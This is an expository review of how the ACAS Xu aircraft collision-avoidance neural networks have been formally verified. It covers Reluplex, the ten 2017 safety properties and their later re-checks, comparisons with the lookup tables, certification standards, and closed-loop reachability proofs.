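Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete. A SAT answer is sound because Reluplex returns SAT only when the current values satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU, which makes the input values a real counterexample.

The solver answers UNSAT when every branch of its search has ended in a contradiction, which can't happen if the network has a counterexample. Consider the values that all the variables take on a counterexample. A pivot only rearranges equations, so these values still satisfy them. A repair changes the current values in the search but none of the constraints. Tightened bounds follow from the existing constraints, so the counterexample stays within them. When the search splits on a ReLU, the counterexample belongs to at least one of the two branches, because the sum entering that ReLU is either at least 0 or at most 0. So at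 least one branch always contains the counterexample, and that branch can't end in a contradiction.

The algorithm is complete because it can't repair forever. Reluplex makes only a limited number of repairs to each pair before a split, and there are finitely many pairs. Once it has split on every ReLU, only linear problems remain, and simplex always finishes these if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the program Katz and colleagues ran used rounded numbers for speed.

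### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing programs. Four of them, CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, are SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas about numbers and other objects. The fifth, Gurobi, is a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer optimisation. They picked two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each asking whether some input makes a particular output at least as large as a given constant. They gave each solver four hours.

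| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi solved three queries and was faster on them than Reluplex, which took 8, 2 and 7 seconds. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly when it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise ran out of time. This fits the idea that Reluplex gained its advantage by avoiding splits.

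The comparison has some weaknesses, though. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues say is usually at least ten times slower than the rounded arithmetic in their own program. The team also had to translate each ReLU into a form that the other programs accept. For Gurobi, they used a pair of on/off variables and a very large constant M, which cancels the constraints of whichever case does not apply. Gurobi first lets the on/off variables take fractional values, and when M is very large, even a small fraction cancels most of a constraint. A smaller M, based on each node's bounds, might have given better results.

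All eight queries also had solutions, so a solver only had to find one suitable input for each. To prove a property, a solver has to show that every branch of the search ends in a contradiction. The ACAS Xu properties that the team later checked are a better test of this.

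## What did the 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu establish?

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks and gave each one to Reluplex. They label a network by its previous advisory and its value of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. N2,9, for example, is the network used when the previous advisory was the second on the list, "weak left", and τ has its ninth value, 100 seconds.

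| | Requirement | Networks | Result | Seconds | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the highest of the five costs | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 463 and 82,419 | 88,388 and 284,515 |
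| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship | 42 | Proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | N1,1 | Proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
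| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | N1,1 | Proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | N1,9 | Timeout | – | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | N2,9 | Violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
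| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the network advises "strong left" even after "weak right" | N3,3 | Proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the network advises "clear of conflict" | N4,5 | Proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

Reluplex reported 130 proofs, 36 violations and five timeouts, counting each property once for every network it applies to. The runs that finished took about ten days in total. Property 1 alone took four and a half days, an average of 2.7 hours per network. For each property, Katz and colleagues averaged the greatest depth of nested splits over the networks they tested. These averages range from 21 to 69, although each network has 300 ReLUs.

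Behind each sentence in the table is a set of numerical limits. Property 1 concerns a score. It requires the cost of "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 for every input with:

- a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (10.6 miles),
- an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second (about 780 miles an hour),
- an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second (about 41 miles an hour).

The two angles can take any value. Property 3 concerns an advisory. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest cost for any input with:

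- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- an angle θ to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead,
- an intruder heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction,
- an ownship speed of at least 980 and an intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

Because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, Katz and colleagues did not claim that it was guaranteed to be sound. Later work supports most of its proofs. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes a different method that calculates the exact set of outputs a network can produce. This method confirmed properties 1, 3 and 4 on every network for which Reluplex had reported a proof.

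### Property 8: an error in the network

Reluplex disproved property 8 by finding an input for which N2,9 advises neither "clear of conflict" nor "weak left". Katz and colleagues compared the network's output for this input with the lookup table, and the two disagreed. Since the table was the standard for correct advice, this showed that the network was wrong, and nobody had to argue about whether the property was reasonable. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

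Simulation had also found this problem, but a search without a guarantee can easily miss such inputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced a faster verifier called ReluVal, tested a well-known adversarial attack on 40 ACAS Xu questions that all had counterexamples. The attack found counterexamples for six of the questions when it started from ten random inputs and for 24 when it started from 50, while ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40.

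### Property 2: a change to the requirement

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is more than ten miles away and barely moving. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of this property were later judged acceptable. They attribute the violations to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, a network may keep advising a turn even though the intruder is far away.

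This explains why "clear of conflict" might not rank first, but property 2 fails only when that advisory ranks last. If the previous advisory was "weak left", a bias towards repetition would put "weak left" first, but it would not explain why "strong right" should also rank above "clear of conflict".

A second difficulty comes from the 2020 study, which tested property 2 on all 45 networks and found that N1,2 to N1,6 violate it too. Katz and colleagues had tested it only on networks whose previous advisory was a turn. The previous advisory for these five networks is "clear of conflict", so a bias towards repetition should have protected them. Alternatively, the costs of the five advisories may be close together when the intruder is so far away, so that small approximation errors could decide which is highest.

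For N1,2, the 2020 study found that the inputs that violate the property fill 104 separate flat-sided regions, rather than a few isolated points. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) rounded the inputs to three decimal places and found at least 23,547 violations on N2,7.

The 2020 study found that 34 of the 36 networks violate property 2, not 35. N3,3 and N4,2 satisfy it, so at least one of the original counterexamples was false. The ReluVal paper attributes false counterexamples for N4,2 and N5,3 to rounding errors. It seems to be wrong about N5,3, since every verifier in the 2020 comparison, including ReluVal, found a violation there. The 2020 study also reports that Reluplex returned a false counterexample for N1,7. For that input, "clear of conflict" had the lowest score of the five advisories, but a violation requires the highest.

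### When the specification gives way

Revising a requirement after a failed check is normal engineering. People often discover that they asked for the wrong thing, and without the verifier, they might not have noticed how these networks rank their advisories. But the revision weakens the remaining results as evidence. If developers drop every requirement that a network fails, the network will satisfy all those that remain, however badly it behaves. To avoid this, they would have to write down the new requirement, justify it by something other than the network's behaviour, and run the verifier again.

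Katz and colleagues did not replace property 2 with a new property. Their explanation suggests a possible replacement, which would require the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or the previous advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. Property 8 already has this form for a different set of encounters, and N2,9 violates it, so a rule that lets the network repeat its previous advisory would still need its own proof.

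A similar choice may explain the scope of properties 3 and 4. The 2017 tests left out N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9, and the 2020 study found that all three violate both properties. Reluplex found each violation in at most three seconds. The exclusion is probably sensible, because these networks are for aircraft that will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds and whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", so there may be no reason to turn. The researchers fitted the requirement to the situation before they published it, which is easier to defend than changing it after seeing the result. But the short descriptions of the two properties don't mention vertical separation, so someone who reads only those would think the properties hold for all 45 networks.

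Other researchers have kept property 2 and changed the networks. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses counterexamples to adjust a network's weights until it satisfies the property. The original training data were unavailable, so the repair used random inputs and treated the old network's outputs as correct. The researchers then checked how closely the repaired network agreed with the old one on inputs that were not counterexamples. This kind of repair can make property 2 true without changing the network much elsewhere. Finding out whether it also improves the advisories would require the table or a simulation.

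### How later verifiers settled the timeouts

A timeout doesn't show whether a property is true or false. Later tools proved property 1 for the four networks that had timed out. ReluVal finished checking the property on all 45 networks in 14,603 seconds, or about four hours. Its successor Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), needed 459 seconds. The 2020 study confirmed that property 1 holds for all 45.

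Property 7 was harder because its input set covers the full range of every input, with any distance up to 60,760 feet and any angles and speeds the network accepts. Reluplex had not finished after a day. ReluVal finished in 9,240 seconds and Neurify in 564, but the papers on both tools give only the running time for this property, not whether it holds.

One can work out the answer from the results of the field's annual competition, which adopted the ten properties as a benchmark. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), one verifier answered all of them, finding that the property holds in 139 cases and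 fails in 47. Three verifiers gave the same totals in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

The 2020 study gives the share that belongs to properties 1 to 4:

| Property | Holds | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 42 | 3 |
| Total for 1 to 4 | 135 | 45 |
| Total for all ten | 139 | 47 |
| Remainder for 5 to 10 | 4 | 2 |

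Reluplex had proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, so these are the four that hold. One of the two violations is property 8, so the other must be property 7. This means N1,9 advises a strong turn in at least one encounter with a large vertical separation. A day of searching in 2017 had found no such encounter, and it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the property was probably true.

### Robustness at five points

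Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same near a given input point. They tested one network at five arbitrary points, using five distances from 0.01 to 0.1. The distance is the most that any single input variable may change. It presumably refers to rescaled variables, since the same number applies to feet, radians and feet per second. If each variable is rescaled so that its full range has length 1, a distance of 0.025 corresponds to about 1,500 feet in ρ and nine degrees in each angle.

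At three of the five points, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same up to the largest distance, 0.1. At the other two, it proved this up to 0.025 but found a different advisory within 0.05. The proofs took much longer as the distance grew. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest distance and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest.

The two failures don't necessarily reveal mistakes. Every collision-avoidance system must change its advisory somewhere, and an input close to such a boundary can't be robust over a large distance. Katz and colleagues therefore expected that engineers would have to set an acceptable distance for each point. The successes cover the surroundings of three points in one of 45 networks.

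A global version of the test would not require choosing points. It uses two copies of the network and requires that any two inputs that are close together produce outputs that are also close. For an ACAS Xu network, the two copies have 600 ReLUs in total, and the proof must cover the full range of inputs. Katz and colleagues managed such proofs only for small networks.

### How much the ten properties cover

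Two of the five people who proposed the properties, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also developed the networks, so the properties came from people who knew what the system should do. The stated aims of the properties were to show that the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories, that regions with the same advisory contain no inconsistent ones, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is large. These are consistency checks, and none states that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. The third aim was not met, because property 7 is false.

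The input sets are small. If the ranges in property 7 are taken as a network's whole input space, the region for properties 1 and 2 occupies about one part in 5,000 of it and contains only encounters where an aircraft flying at roughly the speed of sound is far from one moving at the speed of a car. The region for property 3 occupies about one part in 40 million. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading at exactly 0, so its region has no volume. Volume is a crude measure, since a small region can contain the encounters that matter most. But in property 3 the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time.

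Some of the properties' descriptions in words are also broader than their numerical limits. Katz and colleagues summarise property 6 as a proof that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The property covers only intruders that are at least 40 degrees away from straight ahead and whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of the ownship's. Property 10 has a similar limit on the heading. Neither property covers an intruder at the same distance that is flying across the ownship's path.

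Six of the properties concern a single network, partly because of their content. For example, a statement about a previous "weak left" and a large vertical separation applies only to N2,9. Properties 5 and 6 are not limited to N1,1 by their content, but probably by computing time. Property 6 took 50 hours on one network, and at that rate 45 networks would have taken three months. When the ReluVal team wrote five more properties, one of them extended property 5 to N4,1 and N5,1, with the same numerical ranges. Reluplex failed to finish checking it in two days, while ReluVal took under five minutes.

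The original ten properties also did not include every requirement that experts would accept as sensible. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracted candidate properties from N1,1 by looking for groups of inputs that activate the same nodes and lead to the same advisory. One group contained 51,704 inputs that all led to "clear of conflict". Domain experts confirmed that the resulting property was valid and new to them.

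The postconditions are also weak. For 40 of the 45 networks, the list contains only the first four properties, which restrict nothing except the cost of "clear of conflict". Suppose a program ignored its inputs and always returned a cost of 0 for "strong left", 10 for "clear of conflict", and 20, 30 and 40 for the other three advisories. An aircraft that followed it would fly in circles. The program would still satisfy properties 1 to 4 everywhere, including property 2, which most of the real networks violate, because its cost for "clear of conflict" is below 1,500 and is neither the highest nor the lowest.

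Comparing such a program with the table would rule it out immediately, but none of the ten properties refers to the table's values. A property stating that a network implements the table would have to require the table's advisory throughout the cell around each grid point. The tables that Boniol and colleagues studied have about nine million grid points for each combination of previous advisory and τ.

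## Do the networks reproduce the table, and does the table satisfy the properties?

Boniol and colleagues measured how often five of the 45 networks give the same advisory as the table. For each previous advisory, they took the first of its nine networks and ran it on the grid points where the table advises "clear of conflict" and, separately, on those where it advises a turn.

| Network | Previous advisory | Agreement where the table advises "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
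|---|---|---|---|
| N1,1 | Clear of conflict | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| N2,1 | Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| N3,1 | Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| N4,1 | Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| N5,1 | Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks are least reliable where the aircraft has to manoeuvre. An overall average can hide this if most states need no manoeuvre. If nine states in ten were "clear of conflict", N1,1 would agree with the table on 93.7% of all states. The figures for turns also count mild and serious errors equally. Where the table has "strong left", an output of "weak left" counts the same as "clear of conflict".

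These rates are much lower than the 90–94% that the developers reported for turn advisories with their first network. The most likely reason is that the networks were trained on an earlier version of the tables, whereas Boniol and colleagues cite the December 2020 ACAS Xu standard. They also don't mention restricting the test to τ = 0, the only value these five networks are meant for. So the prototype networks are a poor substitute for the current tables, but a network trained on those tables might do much better.

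### Turning a table into a diagram

Boniol and colleagues turn each table into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends in an answer. This shrinks the tables without approximating them.

Suppose a table has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the intruder is ahead, whether it is closing in, and whether it is near. The advice is "turn" if the intruder is near and is also ahead or closing in, which gives a table with eight rows. A flowchart that asks "ahead?", "closing?" and "near?" in that order needs one copy of the first question, two of the second and four of the third, or seven in total. Two rules make it smaller:

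- If both answers to a question lead to the same place, remove the question.
- If two parts of the chart are identical, keep one and redirect the arrows to it.

If the intruder is neither ahead nor closing in, the advice is "do not turn" whether or not it is near, so that copy of "near?" disappears. The other three copies are identical and merge into one. When the intruder is ahead, both answers to "closing?" now lead to this merged copy, so that copy of "closing?" disappears too. The three remaining questions give the right advice for all eight rows. The order matters, because asking "near?" second would leave four questions.

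For ACAS Xu, the questions are about binary digits. The team numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in a Gray code, a form of binary in which consecutive numbers differ in a single digit. For example, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in ordinary binary, but 010 and 110 in a Gray code. The six inputs of one table take 30 digits. Because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, the Gray code leaves more identical parts to merge.

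Boniol and colleagues built one diagram for each advisory and used a program to search for a good order of questions. For the table with the previous advisory "strong right", the order it found reduced the number of questions from 902,180 to 483,638. The program put the digits of τ last, which suggests that τ affects the advisory less than the other inputs. The team inferred that splitting the networks by τ may not have been the best choice. They then confirmed that the diagrams give the table's advisory for every state in the table.

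They compare the memory needed for one of the five tables:

| Representation | Memory |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB |
| Nine networks with a fallback table for their errors | at least 65 MB |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |

On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded computer, the diagram was also faster, taking 7.4 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, compared with 514 for a network.

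The first row overstates the saving, because the lookup table stores five costs for each state and the diagram stores only the best advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a fairer figure for the table is about 94 MB, which is still more than 30 times the size of the diagram. But ACAS Xu needs the costs to handle several intruders, so for now the diagrams work only for one. Adding the costs would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger.

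### Checking the properties on the tables

A diagram also makes a property easy to check. The team built one diagram for the states in the precondition and another for the required advisory. They combined these with the table's diagram to find states that meet the precondition but have the wrong advisory. If there are none, the combined diagram shrinks to a single "no", which corresponds to UNSAT. Otherwise, every path to "yes" gives a counterexample.

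Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five tables, and property 8 holds on the one table it applies to. So does a new property, which requires "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is directly behind the ownship, on all five. The other four properties fail on some tables:

| Property | Previous advisories for which the table fails | 2017 results for networks with those previous advisories |
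|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Proved, apart from at most four timeouts |
| 2 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Not tested for the first, violated for the other two |
| 5 | Weak right, strong right | Not tested |
| 7 | Weak left, weak right | Not tested |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties that Reluplex had proved for networks do not hold on the tables. The individual cases give little support for this. Katz and colleagues proved property 5 only for N1,1, where the previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies it as well. They never proved property 7 for any network. Their one proof of property 2 was for N3,3, where the previous advisory is "weak right", and that table also satisfies it. (The ReluVal team later checked a version of property 5 on N5,1. If it holds there, that would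 be a possible conflict with the "strong right" table, but not with a 2017 proof.)

That leaves property 1, which requires the cost of "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Property 2 requires that this cost never be the highest. The diagrams store no costs, so the team can't have checked either property on them in its original form. Boniol and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the two properties. Since both have the same input ranges and gave the same result on every table, the team probably replaced each with "the advisory is clear of conflict".

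This would be a different requirement. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a cost of 100, "weak left" a cost of 90, and the other advisories a cost of 200. Both original properties hold, but the replacement property fails because "weak left" has the lowest cost. The team reports that every counterexample was a genuine violation in the original table, but if they compared only advisories, this confirms only violations of the replacement property.

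Checking property 1 on the table's own costs would raise another problem. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, found that the tables add 4,000 to the cost of "clear of conflict" in some regions when the previous advisory was a turn. That addition alone would put the cost above 1,500. The limit of 1,500 was written for the networks' outputs and may not mean the same thing for these tables.

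It is also unclear which values of τ the checks covered. On the table for a previous "clear of conflict", property 5 requires "strong right" in certain encounters, while property 7 rules out strong turns in every encounter. The study reports that both hold, which is possible only if the team used different values of τ for the two properties or if no grid point lies within the narrow ranges of property 5.

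There is better evidence for the opposite case, in which the table satisfies a property and the network does not. Property 8 holds on the "weak left" table but fails on N2,9, which also disagreed with the original table at the counterexample. Property 7 holds on the table for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", but the competition results imply that it fails on N1,9.

### Which one is the ground truth?

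When a table violates a property, one of the two has to change, but the check can't show which. Boniol and colleagues raise this question.

One reason to trust the table is that the optimisation covers every state, while someone writing a one-sentence property can easily overlook a case. Properties 1 and 2 concern an intruder more than ten miles away, with the ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. If the aircraft are flying straight at each other, they could meet in about 46 seconds, so an early turn may be reasonable even though it seems unnecessary at that distance. If the team did replace the properties as suggested above, some of the violations they found could be good advice.

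But the model behind a table can leave something out, as happened with parallel approaches in the early airliner version. If the table is correct by definition, no property can reveal such a mistake. The violations of property 7 could reflect one, because the designers wanted to avoid unnecessary alerts, and a strong turn despite a large vertical separation looks like an unnecessary alert. An expert would have to examine the counterexamples and decide whether to correct the table or narrow the property. Boniol and colleagues do not report such a review.

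A developer who wants to replace the table with a network can ask separately whether the table satisfies the properties. The network then has to reproduce the table, including any mistakes in it, and the developer needs a way to guarantee that it does.

### Falling back on the table

Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement and keep part of it on board for situations where the network gives the wrong advisory. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A network passes the check for a box if every advisory it gives inside the box is also the table's advisory for at least one corner.

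In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so a network that passes gives that advisory throughout the box. The rule is looser for the other boxes. If some corners have "clear of conflict" and others "strong left", the network may advise "clear of conflict" even where the nearest corner has "strong left". Damour and colleagues claim that their system's outputs are guaranteed to match the table's exactly, but the rule does not guarantee this in boxes with mixed corners.

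The team first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that is sound but not complete, for about 15 minutes. They gave the boxes it couldn't decide to two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, which took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the networks. The aircraft carries a list of the boxes where the network failed. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state is in one of them. If it is, the system uses the stored part of the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

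For the original ACAS Xu networks, the list is 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 of the 304,000 boxes, or 13%. The team also trained new networks with the same six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and the list for the new networks is only 4.1 kB, or about 170 boxes. The new networks are no larger, so the improvement must come from the training method and data. This supports the explanation that the prototype networks agree poorly with the current tables because they learned from a different table.

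These results are for τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft, which is usually the worst case, according to Damour and colleagues. Including all speeds would give 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. Even if each box took no longer to check, the slower verifiers would need at least eight months on the same equipment.

A box with five inputs takes 40 bytes to store. If the same share of boxes failed at all speeds, the list for τ = 0 would take about 200 MB for the original networks and less than 1 MB for the new ones. The 65 MB in the memory comparison comes from a doctoral thesis that fixed one of the table's inputs. The memory a fallback needs depends heavily on how well the networks match the table, so the 65 MB figure may not apply to networks that match it better.

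### Rounding the inputs

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposes a simpler method, which rounds every input to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network. If f is the network and q(x) is the grid point nearest to x, the aircraft uses f(q(x)) instead of f(x).

The small example network with the dip at x = 0.5 shows why this helps. If the system first rounds x to 0 or 1, the network never receives 0.5. The system then gives the right advisory for every measurement, and running the network on 0 and on 1 is enough to prove it.

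Jia and Rinard wanted to use the original ACAS Xu data, but the developers said they could not release it for regulatory reasons, so they adapted an open-source system by Julian and Kochenderfer, with a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states for each network. They trained two networks for the situation in property 9. The small one, with five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, chose the table's advisory in 96.9% of states. The large one, with seven hidden layers of 100, did so in 98.5%.

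| Task | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal checks property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Run the network on all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal's running time rose steeply with the size of the network, while the time needed to run the network on every state only about doubled. Once the outputs are recorded, the user can check any number of properties by looking through them. At the speed of the small network, running all 449 million states in the five current tables would take less than four minutes, whereas the 2017 proofs took about ten days.

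The same runs can compare the network with the table at every grid point. A developer could then store the table's advisory for each point where the two disagree. Together, the network and the stored advisories would reproduce the table exactly, even between grid points, if table lookups also use the nearest-point rule.

The user still has to choose the right states for each property. Jia and Rinard count 60 states for property 9, which seems to include only the grid points inside the property's ranges. But an angle of −0.40 radians lies inside the range and rounds to −0.47, which lies outside it, so by their definition the check should also include the states at −0.47. The decision-diagram checks have the same gap if they cover only grid points inside each range.

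Rounding also removes the smooth change between grid points that probably helped the original network in simulation. A finer grid would restore some of that smoothness but take longer to check. The method works only for networks with few inputs, because the number of states multiplies with each added input.

### The standard and the regulators

EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, published the ACAS Xu standard, ED-275, in December 2020. It sets minimum operational performance standards, and Damour and colleagues treat the lookup tables as part of it. A manufacturer that wanted to use networks instead of the tables would have to convince a regulator that they are acceptable.

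The industry has no finished standard for making that case. Damour and colleagues explain that the existing development standards do not suit components that learn from data. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International has been working on the problem since 2019. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for the committee's machine-learning standard, ED-324. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

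The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. It published a proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

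In a 2026 paper, EASA says it expects the developer to show that the system does its job safely and reliably within a declared range of operating conditions. This includes defining the requirements, verifying the system, testing its robustness, monitoring its performance, and controlling the selection and quality of the training data. A formal proof could support part of this, but it would not cover the data or the monitoring.

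The assurance case that Damour and colleagues wrote for their networks with the fallback gives an idea of how much else a manufacturer would need. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Theirs has 120 elements, and the box-by-box comparison with the table supports only some of them. Damour and colleagues consider the ten properties from 2017 insufficient for certification and note that the properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues based a later ACAS Xu argument on the draft machine-learning standard. They warned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

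No regulator appears to have approved a neural-network version of ACAS Xu for flight. In their 2026 study, Boniol and colleagues still describe the certified lookup tables as the logic used in operation.

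## Do proofs about single advisories rule out collisions?

The ten properties from 2017 and the comparisons with the table all concern single runs of a network. In flight, ACAS Xu runs once a second, and each run affects the next. The ownship follows an advisory for one second while the intruder also moves. The system then measures the encounter again and may switch to a different network if the previous advisory or τ has changed. In one 75-second encounter that Bak and Tran simulated, ten of the 45 networks ran one after another.

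A network can therefore satisfy an open-loop property every second and still let the aircraft collide. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and closing in, but allows either direction. A network that alternated between left and right would satisfy the property while the ownship flew almost straight at the intruder.

Julian and Kochenderfer found a similar problem in VerticalCAS, their simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They assumed that the pilot reacts three seconds late. If the intruder is just above the ownship, the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, and the system reverses its advisory. These reversals can repeat until the aircraft come too close. They could prove the system safe with this delay only after adding a rule, outside the networks,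 that blocks a second reversal.

### Reachable sets

A proof of closed-loop safety has to cover every possible encounter. The forward reachable set after t seconds contains every state the system can be in at that time, given a set of starting states. The backward reachable set of a collision contains every state that can lead to it. The system is safe if no forward set contains a collision or, equivalently, if the backward set contains no starting state.

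The small example network shows both directions. It wrongly advises "do not turn" when x is between about 0.417 and 0.583. Suppose x starts between 0 and 0.1 and grows by 0.3 between runs. The forward sets are then 0 to 0.1, 0.3 to 0.4, 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.9 to 1. None of them overlaps the bad range, so no start between 0 and 0.1 leads to a wrong advisory. The backward method gives the same result. It moves the bad range down by 0.3, to between about 0.117 and 0.283, and another step takes it below 0, so it never overlaps the starting range.

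The reachable sets of an aircraft have complicated shapes, so many methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no collision, the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the collision may lie in the part that the system can't reach. For example, a method that can only describe x in quarters of its range would replace "0 to 0.1" with "0 to 0.25". One step later, the range would be 0.3 to 0.55, which includes the wrong advisory at 0.5, although no real run reaches it.

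### Forwards from the start of an encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer applied a forward analysis to HorizontalCAS, their simplified, open-source counterpart of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, so each network needs only three inputs. The analysis works as follows:

1. Divide all possible encounters into 74.1 million small cells.
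2. For each cell and network, use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory the network could give somewhere in the cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.
3. Start with all the cells at τ = 80 seconds. For each cell and each advisory possible in it, calculate a box that contains every position the intruder could have one second later, relative to the ownship. Every cell that overlaps the box counts as reachable.
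4. Repeat step 3 for each following second, adding the cells at the edge of the sensing range each time, since a new intruder could appear there.

By the time τ reached 0, no reachable cell contained a near mid-air collision. After another 115 seconds the reachable set stopped changing, which extends the proof to all later times. The aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

The proof assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and that the intruder flies straight. When the team allowed slightly different turn rates, the reachable set included a near mid-air collision. They also couldn't prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be off by up to 5% of the distance. These failures do not show that the system is unsafe, because the method over-approximates the reachable set.

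Clavière and colleagues object that this analysis checks the aircraft only once a second, so it could miss a collision between two checks. For HorizontalCAS, the one-second interval is probably harmless. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so the distance between them shrinks by less than 200 feet in the half-second before or after a check.

Clavière and colleagues covered every instant in their analysis of five of the real ACAS Xu networks, those for τ = 0. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and assumed that the ownship detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. They divided the circle at that distance into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 boxes of starting states. If the analysis failed for a box, they split it into eight smaller boxes and tried again, up to twice.

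After about 12 days, the analysis had proved that 90.3% of the starting states are safe until the intruder leaves the sensor range. The other 9.7% are undecided. Coverage was lowest, at about 75%, for starting states in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The short sensor range makes the task harder for the networks, which accept distances up to 60,760 feet. Two aircraft 8,000 feet apart and flying at each other at these speeds would collide in about six seconds.

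### Backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the 45 networks safe over their whole range of speeds, angles and distances. They made five assumptions in the system's favour:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and changes its heading only as advised, once a second.
- Every turn has exactly the advised rate, and "clear of conflict" means flying straight on.
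- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once.

A real system has to cope with much worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

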